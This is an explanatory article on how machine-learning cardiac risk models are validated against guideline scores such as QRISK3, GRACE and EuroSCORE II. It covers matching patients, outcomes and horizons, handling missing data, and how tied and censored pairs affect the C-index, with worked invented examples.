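# Validating machine-learning predictors of cardiac events against guideline risk scores

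## Guideline risk scores and the models proposed to replace them

A cardiovascular risk score is a formula or points table that uses a few facts about a patient to estimate their chance of a heart attack, a stroke or death from heart disease within a stated period. Many heart treatments carry some harm or inconvenience for everyone who has them but prevent an event in only a few, so doctors use these scores to direct treatment to people at higher risk. Clinical guideline committees recommend particular scores and tie treatments to particular levels of risk. Researchers have also built machine-learning models, in which a computer learns most of the form of the prediction from patient data, and often report that these models predict better than the guideline scores. Whether a hospital or GP should switch to a model depends on how researchers tested it and on what doctors or patients would do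 differently with its estimates.

### Two patients and two decisions

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends a score called QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 who do not have cardiovascular disease. A GP's software uses more than twenty items, including age, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, and conditions such as diabetes and migraine, to calculate the patient's percentage risk of developing cardiovascular disease within the next ten years. If the risk is 10% or more and lifestyle changes have not been enough, NICE recommends that GPs offer atorvastatin 20 mg, a daily statin tablet that lowers cholesterol.

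The 10% threshold is a judgement about how to weigh the benefits of statins against their side effects. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported NICE's estimate that if 1,000 people with a ten-year risk of 5% take a statin, about 20 of them will avoid heart disease or a stroke. Without the drug about 50 would have had an event, so the statin prevents roughly two in five, and 50 people take it for each one who benefits. If the same proportion held at a risk of 10%, 25 people would take it for each one who benefits. NICE's committee also found that about 16% of people on high-intensity statins report muscle pain, but that the drug causes only around one in twelve of these cases, which works out at about 13 people in 1,000.

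NICE softened the 10% threshold in May 2023. GPs should still offer a statin at 10%, but they should no longer rule one out just because the score is lower, if the patient has an informed preference for taking it or there is reason to think the score is too low. NICE lists several groups whose risk the available scores may underestimate, including people treated for HIV, people with autoimmune disorders and people who have recently stopped smoking. According to NICE's *Review decision* (2025) on a heart-scan product, GPs in England gave a recommended statin or ezetimibe, another cholesterol drug, to about 5.3 million people in 2023 to 2024, almost 900,000 more than the year before. The softer rule probably contributed, though NICE also set a new cholesterol target that year for people who already had heart disease, which would raise the same count. The change makes a better predictor harder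 to sell, because if patients at 7% can have the drug anyway, moving one of them to 11% alters less than it used to.

The second patient is a 67-year-old man who arrives at hospital with chest pain. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, does not show the ST-segment elevation that would mean emergency treatment to reopen an artery. But his blood contains raised levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, so he has had a non-ST-elevation heart attack (NSTEMI). Under NICE's *Acute coronary syndromes* (2020), his doctors give him aspirin and an anti-clotting drug, then estimate his risk of dying within six months, for example with the GRACE (Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events) score.

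GRACE estimates a patient's six-month mortality from age, heart rate, blood pressure, kidney function, signs of heart failure, ECG changes, cardiac blood markers and whether the patient's heart had stopped on admission. A patient with a predicted mortality of 4.5% is at intermediate risk, which NICE defines as above 3.0% and up to 6.0%. For anyone above 3.0%, doctors should consider coronary angiography within 72 hours, in which a cardiologist threads a catheter to the heart, takes X-ray pictures of its arteries and, if necessary, widens a narrowed one. At 2.5%, they would consider treating the patient with drugs and using angiography only if needed. Early angiography reduces deaths and heart attacks over the following two years, but it also increases major bleeding and the risk of death in the first four months, particularly for people at low risk. NICE also warns that some younger patients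 with a low predicted mortality are still at high risk of other cardiac events and may benefit from early angiography.

### The other scores in common use

After a heart attack, doctors may also use TIMI, named after the Thrombolysis in Myocardial Infarction trials. *2025 Acute Coronary Syndromes Management Guideline* (Rao, 2025) describes two versions. The first, for patients like the man above, gives one point for each of seven items, such as being 65 or older or having taken aspirin in the past week, and predicts death, heart attack or an urgent procedure to restore blood flow within 14 days. The second, for ST-elevation heart attacks, predicts death within 30 days. Neither GRACE nor TIMI is meant to diagnose a heart attack.

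Doctors use the HEART score in the emergency department, before they know whether a patient's chest pain comes from the heart. They give zero, one or two points each for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, and a total of three or less supports sending the patient home without further cardiac testing.

For prevention, much of Europe uses SCORE2, which predicts fatal and non-fatal cardiovascular disease over ten years and has separate versions for countries with lower and higher rates of disease. The United States moved to a set of equations called PREVENT in March 2026, with the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026). According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, PREVENT estimates ten-year risk for people aged 30 to 79 and thirty-year risk for those aged 30 to 59. Statins are recommended from a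 ten-year risk of 5% and considered reasonable, after discussion, from 3%. An American with a PREVENT risk of 6% is therefore advised to take a statin, while an English patient with a QRISK3 score of 6% is offered a choice. The two percentages also cover different outcomes, since the PREVENT figure covers heart attacks and strokes, while QRISK3 also counts some milder conditions, such as angina.

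### What a machine-learning model does differently

Most prevention scores come from a regression, a formula that adds up the patient's risk factors with fixed weights. A typical form is

risk by time *t* = 1 − S₀(*t*)^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where each *x* is a risk factor measured as a difference from the average patient, each β is its weight, and S₀(*t*) is the share of average patients still free of an event at time *t*. With S₀ = 0.95 at ten years, the average patient has a risk of 5%. A patient whose weighted risk factors add up to 0.8 has a risk of 1 − 0.95^2.23, or about 10.8%, and crosses the English threshold. Anyone with a calculator can see which factor pushed the total up.

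A machine-learning model may use different inputs from a guideline risk score. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence-based prediction models for cardiovascular disease* (van Smeden, Heinze and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes structured data, which fit in a spreadsheet, from unstructured data such as the free text of health records, medical images and heart tracings. CaRi-Heart, the product in NICE's review, estimates inflammation around the coronary arteries from CT scans, combines that with the amount of arterial disease and the usual risk factors, and sorts patients by their risk of a fatal cardiac event over eight years.

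A new model does not need more inputs than the guideline score, though. In *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*, Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues kept the nine GRACE variables and changed only the form of the model, to boosted trees. A decision tree splits patients by yes-or-no rules (heart rate above 100? creatinine above some level?) and gives each final group a value. Boosting builds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds their values to make the prediction. A fast pulse can then count for more when blood pressure is low, without a statistician specifying that combination beforehand.

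Over five years, the NHS invited only about 60% of eligible people to a health check and half of those came, so most people are missing some of the measurements. To work with fewer inputs, Dziopa (2026), in *Accurate machine learning-based CVD risk prediction in primary care*, trained 4,096 models on different combinations of 14 predictors, so that a doctor can pick whichever fits the data already on file. The models ranked patients about as well as SCORE2, so the gain is that more people can be scored, which may be more useful than better accuracy.

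Nobody can read a flexible model made of hundreds of trees the way a doctor reads a points table. Wenzl and colleagues applied SHAP, a technique that assigns each input a share of the prediction, but knowing that creatinine contributed a lot does not explain why it did. Complex models also need far more patients than regressions do, and van Smeden and colleagues note that no formal rule exists for how many a neural network requires. They also cite a systematic review in which machine learning did not outperform traditional regression, and count more than 360 existing models for cardiovascular disease in the general population, few of which anyone uses.

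### Events, horizons and patients who drop out of view

Many of these models predict major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE), a combined outcome that a patient meets by having any one event on a list. The list is usually cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, but it varies between studies, and the choice of events can change a result. Rao describes the COPS trial, which tested the anti-inflammatory drug colchicine after a heart attack or unstable angina. The main outcome included death from any cause, and the difference between colchicine and placebo was not statistically significant. When the researchers later included only cardiovascular deaths in the list, the result favored colchicine. The colchicine group had more deaths than the placebo group, but most were non-cardiovascular, and the second list left those out. Some lists also include procedures to reopen arteries, which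 depend partly on a doctor's decision, so the predictions of a model trained on such a list partly reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' heart disease.

The prediction horizon is the period the risk refers to. GRACE alone has versions for the hospital stay, six months, one year and three years, and the same percentage means something different in each. NICE's 3% is a risk of death within six months. Wenzl and colleagues describe current guidelines as also supporting early angiography above a GRACE risk of 3%, but that is the risk of dying in hospital, and a patient who reaches it is much sicker. When the prediction is made matters as much as the horizon. Van Smeden and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting, before a heart-valve procedure, which patients would die in hospital. Its inputs included complications that occur after the procedure, so no doctor could have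 used it at the intended time.

Long-term risk is also harder to estimate because some people move away or the study ends before they have been followed for ten years. Statisticians call it censoring when follow-up stops before an event has been observed. For example, a study might follow 1,000 people, of whom 40 have an event in the first five years. At year five, 400 others are lost to follow-up, and 28 of the remaining 560 have an event in the next five years. Counting the lost patients as healthy gives a ten-year risk of 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%. Leaving them out altogether gives 68 in 600, or 11.3%. The standard method counts each person for as long as they were followed. In the first five years, 96% had no event, and 95% of those still followed had none in the next five, so 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2% stayed free of an event and the risk is 8.8%. This assumes that the people who left had the same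 risk as those who stayed. Deaths from other causes need separate handling, since someone who has died of cancer cannot go on to have a heart attack.

Researchers fit a model on development data and test it on separate validation data. The separation matters most for flexible models, which can learn chance patterns in one set of patients along with the real ones. Wenzl and colleagues developed their one-year model on 400,054 patients from England, Wales and Northern Ireland, using four fifths for training and one fifth for internal validation. They then tested the finished model on patients from seven other countries, which is called external validation.

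### Right and wrong predictions at a threshold

Once a doctor acts on a threshold, every prediction falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented and describe 1,000 people at check-ups, using the 10% threshold.

| | Event within ten years | No event within ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 10% or more | 50 (true positives) | 250 (false positives) | 300 |
| Predicted risk below 10% | 30 (false negatives) | 670 (true negatives) | 700 |
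| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Five measures come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with an event whom the model placed at or above the threshold: 50 of 80, or 62.5%.
- The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, the share of people with an event whom the model placed below the threshold: 30 of 80, or 37.5%.
- Specificity is the share of people without an event whom the model placed below the threshold: 670 of 920, or 72.8%.
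- Positive predictive value is the share of people at or above the threshold who go on to have an event: 50 of 300, or 16.7%.
- The event rate below the threshold is the share of people placed below it who go on to have an event: 30 of 700, or 4.3%.

The miss rate and the event rate below the threshold both count the 30 people who had an event despite a low score, but the miss rate divides by all events and the event rate divides by all patients below the threshold. A paper can therefore truthfully report that only 4.3% of "low-risk" patients had an event even though the model missed more than a third of all events. A patient with a high score who stays well because of a statin counts as a false positive, although the prediction may have been sound.

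### What a validation has to establish

A risk model should give higher risks to patients who go on to have events than to those who don't. NICE's committee thought no existing prevention score, including QRISK3, was very good at this, so there is room to improve.

A model can rank patients well and still get their risks wrong. If a fault doubled every prediction, the ranking would stay the same, but a patient whose true risk is 6% would score 12% and be offered a statin.

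A new model also has to classify patients better than the guideline score at the risk threshold doctors use to decide on treatment, and the additional events it correctly predicts have to justify the additional people treated because of it. It has to meet both requirements in hospitals and countries that supplied none of its development data.

The hardest thing to show about a risk score is that using it improves patients' outcomes, and studies have not shown this for the established scores. Rao reports that GRACE predicts death or a further heart attack better than doctors' judgement in some groups of patients, but that there is still insufficient evidence that using risk scores routinely in hospital reduces cardiovascular events.

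## Setting up a fair comparison with the guideline score

Researchers who introduce a machine-learning model for heart disease usually compare it with a guideline risk score by reporting how well each ranks patients by risk. The common measure is the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk. A random ranking gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as death in hospital, the C-index equals the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. New models often beat the guideline score by only 0.01 or 0.02, and choices researchers make before calculating anything can create or hide a gap of that size.

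### The same patients

A score's C-index varies with the data used to test it. QRISK3's developers reported 0.858 for men, from a validation on 1.3 million GP patients. *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction* (Liu, Krentz and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.727 for the same formula on another set of English GP records. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.695 in UK Biobank, a study that recruited about half a million volunteers.

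Differences between the patients explain much of the difference in results. QRISK3 covers ages 25 to 84, while UK Biobank recruited people between 40 and 69. Patients are easier to rank by risk when their ages vary more, because age accounts for so much of the risk. Liu and colleagues think their figure is lower than others because they matched predictions to events over a true ten-year period.

A developer who tests a model on one group and quotes the score's C-index from another can therefore make the model look better or worse than it should. A new model that reached 0.75 for men in UK Biobank would clearly improve on QRISK3 there, but it would look worse next to the figure of 0.858. The model and the score have to be tested on the same people, and neither should have been built with those people's data. UK Biobank was one of the sources for SCORE2, so Kastrati and colleagues repeated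 their analysis with SCORE2 weights fitted without it, and the results hardly changed.

### The same outcome

Kastrati and colleagues compared QRISK3, SCORE2 and PREVENT in 302,670 people who were eligible for all three and had complete data. Each score has its own list of events, so they tested every score on every list. Over ten years, 1.6% of the women had an event on SCORE2's list, 1.9% had one on PREVENT's, which in this version included heart failure, and 4.2% had one on QRISK3's. These are the AUROCs for women:

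| Score | Events on SCORE2's list | Events on PREVENT's list | Events on QRISK3's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 0.741 | 0.747 | 0.724 |
| PREVENT | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.714 |
| SCORE2 | 0.733 | 0.737 | 0.709 |

In women, changing the list of events moved QRISK3's result by 0.023, while the three scores never differed by more than 0.015 on any one list. If a developer trained a model to predict the events on PREVENT's list and it reached 0.740 in these women, it would fall short of QRISK3's 0.747 on that list. Reported beside QRISK3's 0.724 on its own list, the same model would appear better by 0.016. The list mattered less in men, for whom every result fell between 0.681 and 0.695.

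A mismatch can also put the score at a disadvantage when both numbers come from the same list. *Comparative study of coronary artery disease prediction* (Harmadha, Wang and Masood, 2025) compares QRISK3 with machine-learning models for predicting coronary artery disease. QRISK3 also estimates the risk of stroke, and one of its inputs is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes much more likely. If a patient scores high mainly because of atrial fibrillation and then has a stroke, such a test counts the high score as an error. A model trained only on coronary disease learns to give atrial fibrillation less weight. Reporting results for both tools on both outcomes would show how much of the gap comes from the change of target.

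### The same horizon

If a score gives 1,000 people a ten-year risk of 10% but researchers follow them for only five years, perhaps 45 will have had an event. The score will seem to have overestimated their risk about twofold, though it may be right over the full ten years. For this reason, *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* advises caution when comparing its model, built from five years of Jordanian health records, with QRISK3 and other ten-year calculators.

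Using the wrong time horizon can also make a score worse at ranking patients by risk. After a heart attack, low blood pressure and a fast pulse are signs that a patient may die within days, but they may be less useful for predicting who will have a stroke three years later. A published score's weights are fixed, so it can't adjust to the longer period as a model trained on three years of follow-up can.

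### The current score, for the people it was made for

In the United States, the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations replaced the Framingham score and have since been replaced by PREVENT, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. A new model should be compared with the score in current use. Yet as recently as 2022, van Smeden and colleagues gave Framingham as an example of an established score that a new ten-year model might be compared with. In a study of 1.2 million health records from northern California, included in *Risk Factors for Cardiovascular Disease*, boosted trees reached a C-index of 0.81 to 0.83, against about 0.79 for the Pooled Cohort Equations. That was a fair test when those equations were the American standard. Three major American guidelines now use PREVENT instead, so the study does not show whether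 the trees would beat the score American doctors use today.

PREVENT may be harder to beat. NYU Langone Health's *New heart disease risk prediction tool validated globally* describes a 2026 validation in more than 6.4 million people from North America, Europe, Asia and other regions, with about 300,000 cardiovascular events over 5.5 years. PREVENT ranked patients best in the lower-risk groups, and its predicted risks were much closer to the observed rates than those of the Pooled Cohort Equations. The same project validated SCORE2, according to the University of Lleida's *Faculty members from the Faculty of Medicine participate in an international study*. NYU researchers helped develop PREVENT and led this validation, which covers little more than half of the ten-year horizon. The UK Biobank comparison was independent, followed most people for the full ten years, and had more modest results.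 All three scores mostly overestimated risk there, probably in part because people who volunteer for research tend to be healthier than average.

In Britain, the right comparator is still QRISK3 rather than the newest published formula, QRISK4. Liu and colleagues note that QRISK4's code was not available and that British guidelines had not adopted it. A model that outperforms QRISK3 may soon have to be tested against QRISK4.

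A comparison is also unfair if the guideline score is poorly suited to the patients. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026), in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, give the example of acute type A aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that needs emergency surgery. EuroSCORE II, a general score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, substantially underestimates deaths in these patients. It also omits whether the tear has cut off the blood supply to other organs, which strongly affects survival. GERAADA, a score designed for dissection, uses nine facts known before the operation and has held up in tests in Europe, Asia and the United States. Developers rarely compare their models with it, though, and EuroSCORE II is much easier to beat in these patients.

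### Missing inputs

Health records often lack data that a risk score needs. PREVENT requires laboratory results, and *The coverage gap in PREVENT* warns that these are often missing for the people who most need an accurate prediction. Researchers then have to decide how to handle the missing results.

One option is to count a missing item as zero. Park, Okeke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multichamber Myocardial Strain for Cardiovascular Risk Stratification in Liver Transplant Recipients*, a study of 309 patients at a hospital in St. Louis, 65 of whom had a major cardiovascular event after their transplant. They compared machine-learning models with two points scores for transplant patients, CAD-LT and CAR-OLT. CAR-OLT gives points for respiratory failure, but the records of 118 patients did not show whether they had it, and the researchers counted all of them as not having it. For the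 machine-learning models, they estimated missing values from each patient's other data.

The risk scores still did at least as well as the machine-learning models. CAR-OLT had a C-index of 0.670 and CAD-LT 0.663. The best machine-learning model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees grown on random samples of the patients, reached 0.636. XGBoost, a common form of boosted trees, reached 0.599, and a regression reached 0.603. With so few events, the margins of error overlap widely, and the study can't show that the scores are better. But the models did not outperform the scores even with the advantage of training on patients from the same hospital. They used 25 inputs and had 65 events to learn from, or 2.6 events per input, when the usual advice is 10 to 20.

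Leaving out patients with missing data is not much better. Van Smeden and colleagues warn that it creates unrealistic expectations of how a model will perform in daily practice. A fairer method is to fill the gaps in the same way for the score and the model, then report separately how many patients each could assess in a real clinic. In the Californian study, machine learning left 25% fewer people unassessed than the Pooled Cohort Equations did, which is an advantage even if its accuracy is no better.

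When hospitals did not record some of a guideline score's inputs in earlier years, the best remedy is sometimes to exclude those years. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* (Sinha, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used the national registry of heart operations but excluded data from before 2012, because British hospitals did not routinely record some of EuroSCORE II's inputs until then. Less than 1% of values were missing from the remaining data.

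### New algorithm, new data, or both

A new model may beat a published score because its algorithm is better, its inputs are richer, or its training patients more closely resembled the test patients. Researchers can only tell these explanations apart by changing one factor at a time.

Running a new algorithm on the guideline score's inputs shows whether it can get more out of the same information. The study also needs a regression fitted to the same inputs and training data, because the published score's weights come from other hospitals and often an earlier period, while the new model was trained on local patients. If the new algorithm beats the published score but not the refitted regression, its advantage came from the newer or more local data, and a hospital could get the same benefit from an ordinary regression. Recalibrating the published score to local event rates is a smaller step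 that corrects its predicted risks but usually does not change how it ranks patients.

Sinha and colleagues ran this comparison on 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK, of whom 6,258 died. They trained their models on operations up to the end of 2016, using the 18 inputs of EuroSCORE II, and tested them on operations from 2017 to March 2019. In a later paper, *A machine learning algorithm-based risk prediction score for in-hospital/30-day mortality* (2024), Sinha, Dong and colleagues gave XGBoost more of the registry's information, using the same years but slightly fewer patients. The last row of the table comes from that paper.

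| Model | Inputs | Data behind the weights | AUROC, 2017 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE II | 18 | More than 22,000 patients in 43 countries | 0.818 |
| Refitted regression | Same 18 | UK operations, 2012 to 2016 | 0.822 |
| XGBoost | Same 18 | UK operations, 2012 to 2016 | 0.834 |
| XGBoost | 23 | UK operations, 2012 to 2016 | 0.846 |

On the same inputs, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.834 for predicting death, compared with 0.818 for EuroSCORE II. Refitting the regression raised its AUC to 0.822, so refitting accounts for 0.004 of the 0.016 difference and the change of algorithm for the other 0.012. An AUC of 0.834 means that in 834 of 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. The researchers called the clinical impact of the improvement modest.

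Even XGBoost's 0.012 lead may partly reflect how the researchers set up the regression. One of the 18 inputs is the New York Heart Association class, which grades a patient's symptoms from I (none) to IV (symptoms at rest). In the registry, 2.1% of patients in class I died, 1.6% in class II, 3.4% in class III and 10.8% in class IV. The researchers coded inputs like this one on an ordered scale. If the regression treats that code as a single number, each step up in class must multiply the odds of death by the same amount, which plainly doesn't fit these figures. XGBoost's decision trees can separate class IV from the other classes. A regression with a separate weight for each class would not have this disadvantage, and XGBoost's lead over it might be smaller.

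Adding inputs while keeping the algorithm the same shows how much the new information improves prediction. Park and colleagues did this with strain, an ultrasound measure of how much the heart muscle stretches and shortens with each beat. Adding strain raised the C-index by 0.019 for the random forest and 0.028 for XGBoost, and lowered it by 0.013 for the regression, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Strain still ranked among the most important inputs in a SHAP analysis, which divides each prediction among the model's inputs. An input can rank highly this way and still add little, because the model may be using it in place of other inputs that carry much the same information.

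Liu and colleagues gave their models QRISK3's inputs, then added the QRISK3 score itself. The score is calculated entirely from those inputs, yet the random forest's AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.738 for men and from 0.771 to 0.778 for women. These gains are within the margin of error. If they are real, the forest had not learned from its own sample everything that QRISK3's developers had learned from almost eight million people.

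A study that changes the algorithm and the inputs together can show that one finished tool ranks patients better than another, but not that machine learning was necessary. A regression with the same new inputs might have done just as well and would be easier to check.

### What changed after the early reviews

For some years the standard view was that machine learning does not beat regression, at least with the kind of data that risk scores use. Van Smeden and colleagues cite a systematic review that supports this view. Magouliotis and colleagues think this is because a surgical score uses a short list of variables that experts chose for their ability to predict death, and a simple sum already captures most of the predictive information in them. They expect flexible models to do better with images and heart tracings.

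Larger studies have since made the answer a little more favorable to machine learning. Sinha and colleagues first found no significant difference at a single hospital, then some advantage for machine learning when they pooled published studies, and then the gain of 0.012 in the national registry. In France, a transformer, a type of neural network, reached 0.834 in 165,640 heart surgery patients, the same as XGBoost in the UK, and also beat EuroSCORE II. But in a study of 8,493 bypass surgery patients, logistic regression ranked patients by risk better than any of the machine-learning models.

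The result of a same-inputs comparison can also depend on the test data. Liu and colleagues gave their regressions the same interaction terms as QRISK3, so that the effect of one risk factor could depend on another. On a random sample of English records, their random forest scored higher than the regression, with 0.732 against 0.721 for men and 0.771 against 0.758 for women. On practices in London, which had supplied no training data, the regression scored higher, with 0.723 against 0.704 for men and 0.766 against 0.730 for women.

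London's patients were more deprived and more ethnically diverse, which probably hurt the forest. The data split may also have contributed. The researchers divided records at random, and one person could supply several records from different years, so some people were probably in both the training and the test data. A flexible model can benefit from having seen a patient before, while a regression with a few dozen weights can benefit much less. The paper's conclusion that machine learning outperforms conventional approaches is based on the random sample, but the London result is more relevant to a GP whose practice supplied no training data.

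### When the new model has more information

The biggest reported gains tend to come from models with inputs that the guideline score doesn't use. *Can Cardiac MRI-Based AI Enhance Long-Term Risk Stratification in Acute STEMI Cases?* (Hall, 2026) reports on a Chinese study of 1,066 patients with ST-elevation heart attacks. A machine-learning model trained on clinical data and cardiac MRI scans predicted major adverse cardiovascular events over a median of 40 months with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.66 for GRACE and 0.62 for TIMI.

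Nearly every choice in this comparison works against the two scores. GRACE and TIMI use what doctors know when the patient is admitted, before anyone has done an MRI scan. Both are mainly for predicting deaths in these patients, over 30 days for TIMI and at most three years for GRACE, but the researchers tested them on a broader set of events over a longer period. They did include a second comparator, a model built from clinical data, and it reached 0.86. So most of the gap between GRACE and the new model was there without the scans, which added about 0.05. That is still a large gain if it holds up elsewhere, and 0.05 is the figure to weigh against the cost of an MRI scan, rather than the 0.25 between the new model and GRACE. (NICE also objected to the comparator in the evidence for CaRi-Heart, which likewise takes its extra information from a scan.)

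Developers can reasonably defend extra inputs when hospitals already collect them. Sinha and colleagues narrowed the inputs for their later model from 61 to 23, and they stress that hospitals were already collecting all of them for the national audit. A surgeon who has the information on file has no reason to ignore it just because EuroSCORE II omits it. The Jordanian model's developers similarly say that their records let them include patients' treatment and how much their blood pressure varies, which the usual scores mostly leave out.

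The reply is good when a hospital is choosing between two tools and has the data. It works less well for cardiac MRI, which many hospitals don't do routinely after a heart attack. It also doesn't show that the hospital needs machine learning. Sinha and colleagues had planned but not yet fitted a regression to the larger set of inputs, so we don't know how much of the rise from 0.834 to 0.846 a regression could match.

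Some extra inputs are also less useful than they look. The 23 inputs include a code for the hospital, which hospitals outside the registry don't have. Surgeons also use these scores to judge whether a hospital has more deaths than expected, and that doesn't work if the prediction already includes the hospital's higher death rate. The inputs also include the surgeon's seniority. In the registry, 3.2% of patients died when a consultant operated and 1.1% when a registrar, a doctor still in training, did. Consultants presumably take the harder cases, so the prediction partly reflects the surgical team's own judgement of the patient's risk.

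A fair comparison also excludes inputs that are not known before the operation. Magouliotis and colleagues list a study of 5,443 patients in which a random forest reached 0.87 and its comparators 0.70 to 0.74, but the forest's inputs included information from the operation itself. In the bypass study where regression performed best, one of the two leading inputs was the patient's hours on a ventilator. The 23-input model has a milder version of the problem because it uses the number of bypass grafts. A surgeon can plan that number beforehand, but the registry records how many grafts the patient actually received.

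## What the C-index measures and how it can mislead

Even when researchers test a new model and a guideline score on the same patients, the gap between the two C-indices can grow, disappear or change sign depending on how the software handles tied patients and those who dropped out.

### Counting pairs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death in hospital, the AUROC is the proportion of pairs, each with one patient who had the event and one who did not, that the model ranks correctly. If 80 of 1,000 patients have an event, there are 80 × 920 = 73,600 such pairs, and a model that ranks 55,200 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75.

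When follow-up lasts for years and some patients leave early, two patients form a comparable pair for the C-index only if the records show which of them had the event first, so the one with the shorter follow-up must have had the event. Here are five invented patients:

| Patient | What happened | Guideline points | Model's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Event at year 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| B | Event at year 4 | 2 | 0.20 |
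| C | Left the study at year 5 without an event | 2 | 0.22 |
| D | Event at year 7 | 2 | 0.12 |
| E | No event by year 10 | 1 | 0.05 |

A had an event before anything happened to the other four, which gives four comparable pairs. B adds three, with C, D and E, and D adds one, with E. Nobody knows whether C went on to have an event before D or E did, so those two pairs don't count, leaving eight. The model orders seven of them correctly but rates C's risk slightly above B's, so its C-index is 7/8, or 0.875.

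Frank Harrell, a statistician, and his colleagues proposed this calculation in 1982. In symbols it is

C = Σ Δᵢ · I(Tᵢ < Tⱼ) · I(Mᵢ > Mⱼ) ÷ Σ Δᵢ · I(Tᵢ < Tⱼ)

where the sums run over all pairs of patients *i* and *j*. *T* is the time at which a patient had the event or left follow-up, Δᵢ is 1 if patient *i* had the event and 0 otherwise, *M* is the predicted risk, and I(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The bottom line counts the comparable pairs and the top line counts the correctly ordered ones.

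### Ties and points scores

The guideline score puts A above everyone else, and B and D above E, which makes six correct pairs. But B, C and D all have two points, so the score can't separate B from C or B from D. Its C-index depends on what the software does with those two ties:

| Treatment of ties | Points score | Model | Model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6/8 = 0.750 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
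| Count each as half | 7/8 = 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Drop the tied pairs | 6/6 = 1.000 | 0.875 | −0.125 |

Counting a tie as half is the usual choice, as Hartman and Richards (2026) note in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models*, and it is the most defensible one. A doctor who tossed a coin to choose between two patients with equal points would be right half the time. Dropping ties favors vague scores. For example, a score that gave one point to A and none to anybody else would get a perfect 4/4, because all its other pairs would be dropped. Counting ties as failures penalizes vague scores too heavily. A useless score that gave everyone the same number would get 0 instead of 0.5.

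The five-patient example exaggerates the effect of ties, but the effect persists in large studies. The TIMI score for patients without ST elevation has seven one-point items, so thousands of patients share eight possible totals. Suppose such a score orders 50% of comparable pairs correctly and 30% wrongly, and ties the other 20%. Its C-index is 0.50 if ties count as wrong, 0.60 if they count as half correct, and 0.625 if they are excluded. A machine-learning model with a C-index of 0.62 and hardly any ties would then score 0.12 higher, 0.02 higher or 0.005 lower. Papers that compare a model with a points score need to state which rule they used. If a paper doesn't mention ties, readers have reason to distrust a small gain.

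### Patients who leave early, and risks that cross

Harrell's C-index also depends on how many patients are lost to follow-up. A patient who leaves at year 5 can't form a comparable pair with anyone who has a later event, so the more patients a study loses, the larger the share of pairs that come from early events. If a model ranks early events well and late ones badly, it will get a higher C-index in a study that loses many patients than in one that keeps them.

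Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures*, correct for this by giving more weight to the pairs that were more likely to go missing. They estimate G(t), the chance that a patient is still under follow-up at time *t*, and multiply each pair by 1/G(Tᵢ)², where Tᵢ is the time of the earlier event. G is squared because both patients have to remain in the study that long. In the example, nobody had left when A and B had their events, so their seven pairs keep a weight of 1. By year 7, one of the three remaining people had left, so G is 2/3 and the pair of D and E gets a weight of 9/4. The model's C-index becomes (6 + 2.25)/(7 + 2.25), or 0.892. The points score's C-index, with half credit for ties, is also 0.892.

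These weights can become very large. If only 5% of patients are still under follow-up at year 14, one event at that point gives each of its pairs a weight of 400, and a few people largely determine the result. Uno and colleagues therefore count only events before a cut-off time chosen in advance. They tried their method on 3,087 people in the Framingham Heart Study, most of whom had between ten and thirteen years of follow-up. With cut-offs of 8, 10 and 12 years, the results were very close to Harrell's 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.77), but with a cut-off of 14 years the uncertainty grew markedly. Harrell's version therefore works well enough when nearly everyone has similar follow-up, but Uno's is better when many people leave early or follow-up differs a lot between patients, provided that plenty of them reached the cut-off.

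Uno's correction assumes that people who leave follow-up have the same risk of an event as those who stay. Health records often break that assumption because frail patients stop coming to the clinic. In *Position*, a paper against chasing the C-index, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) simulated data with known event times and gradually strengthened the link between leaving and having an event. As the link strengthened, the true C-index of their regression fell from 0.634 to 0.609. The estimates from the incomplete data moved further from the true values, and in some cases could make a worsening model appear to improve.

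Both formulas need a single risk for each patient, which is awkward when the ranking changes over time. Suppose a model predicts that a patient who has just had heart surgery has a 6% risk of death within one year and 10% within ten, while a patient on drug treatment has risks of 1% and 20%. If the surgical patient dies at one year and researchers rank the two by ten-year risk, the pair counts as an error, even though the model predicted a higher risk for the surgical patient in that first year.

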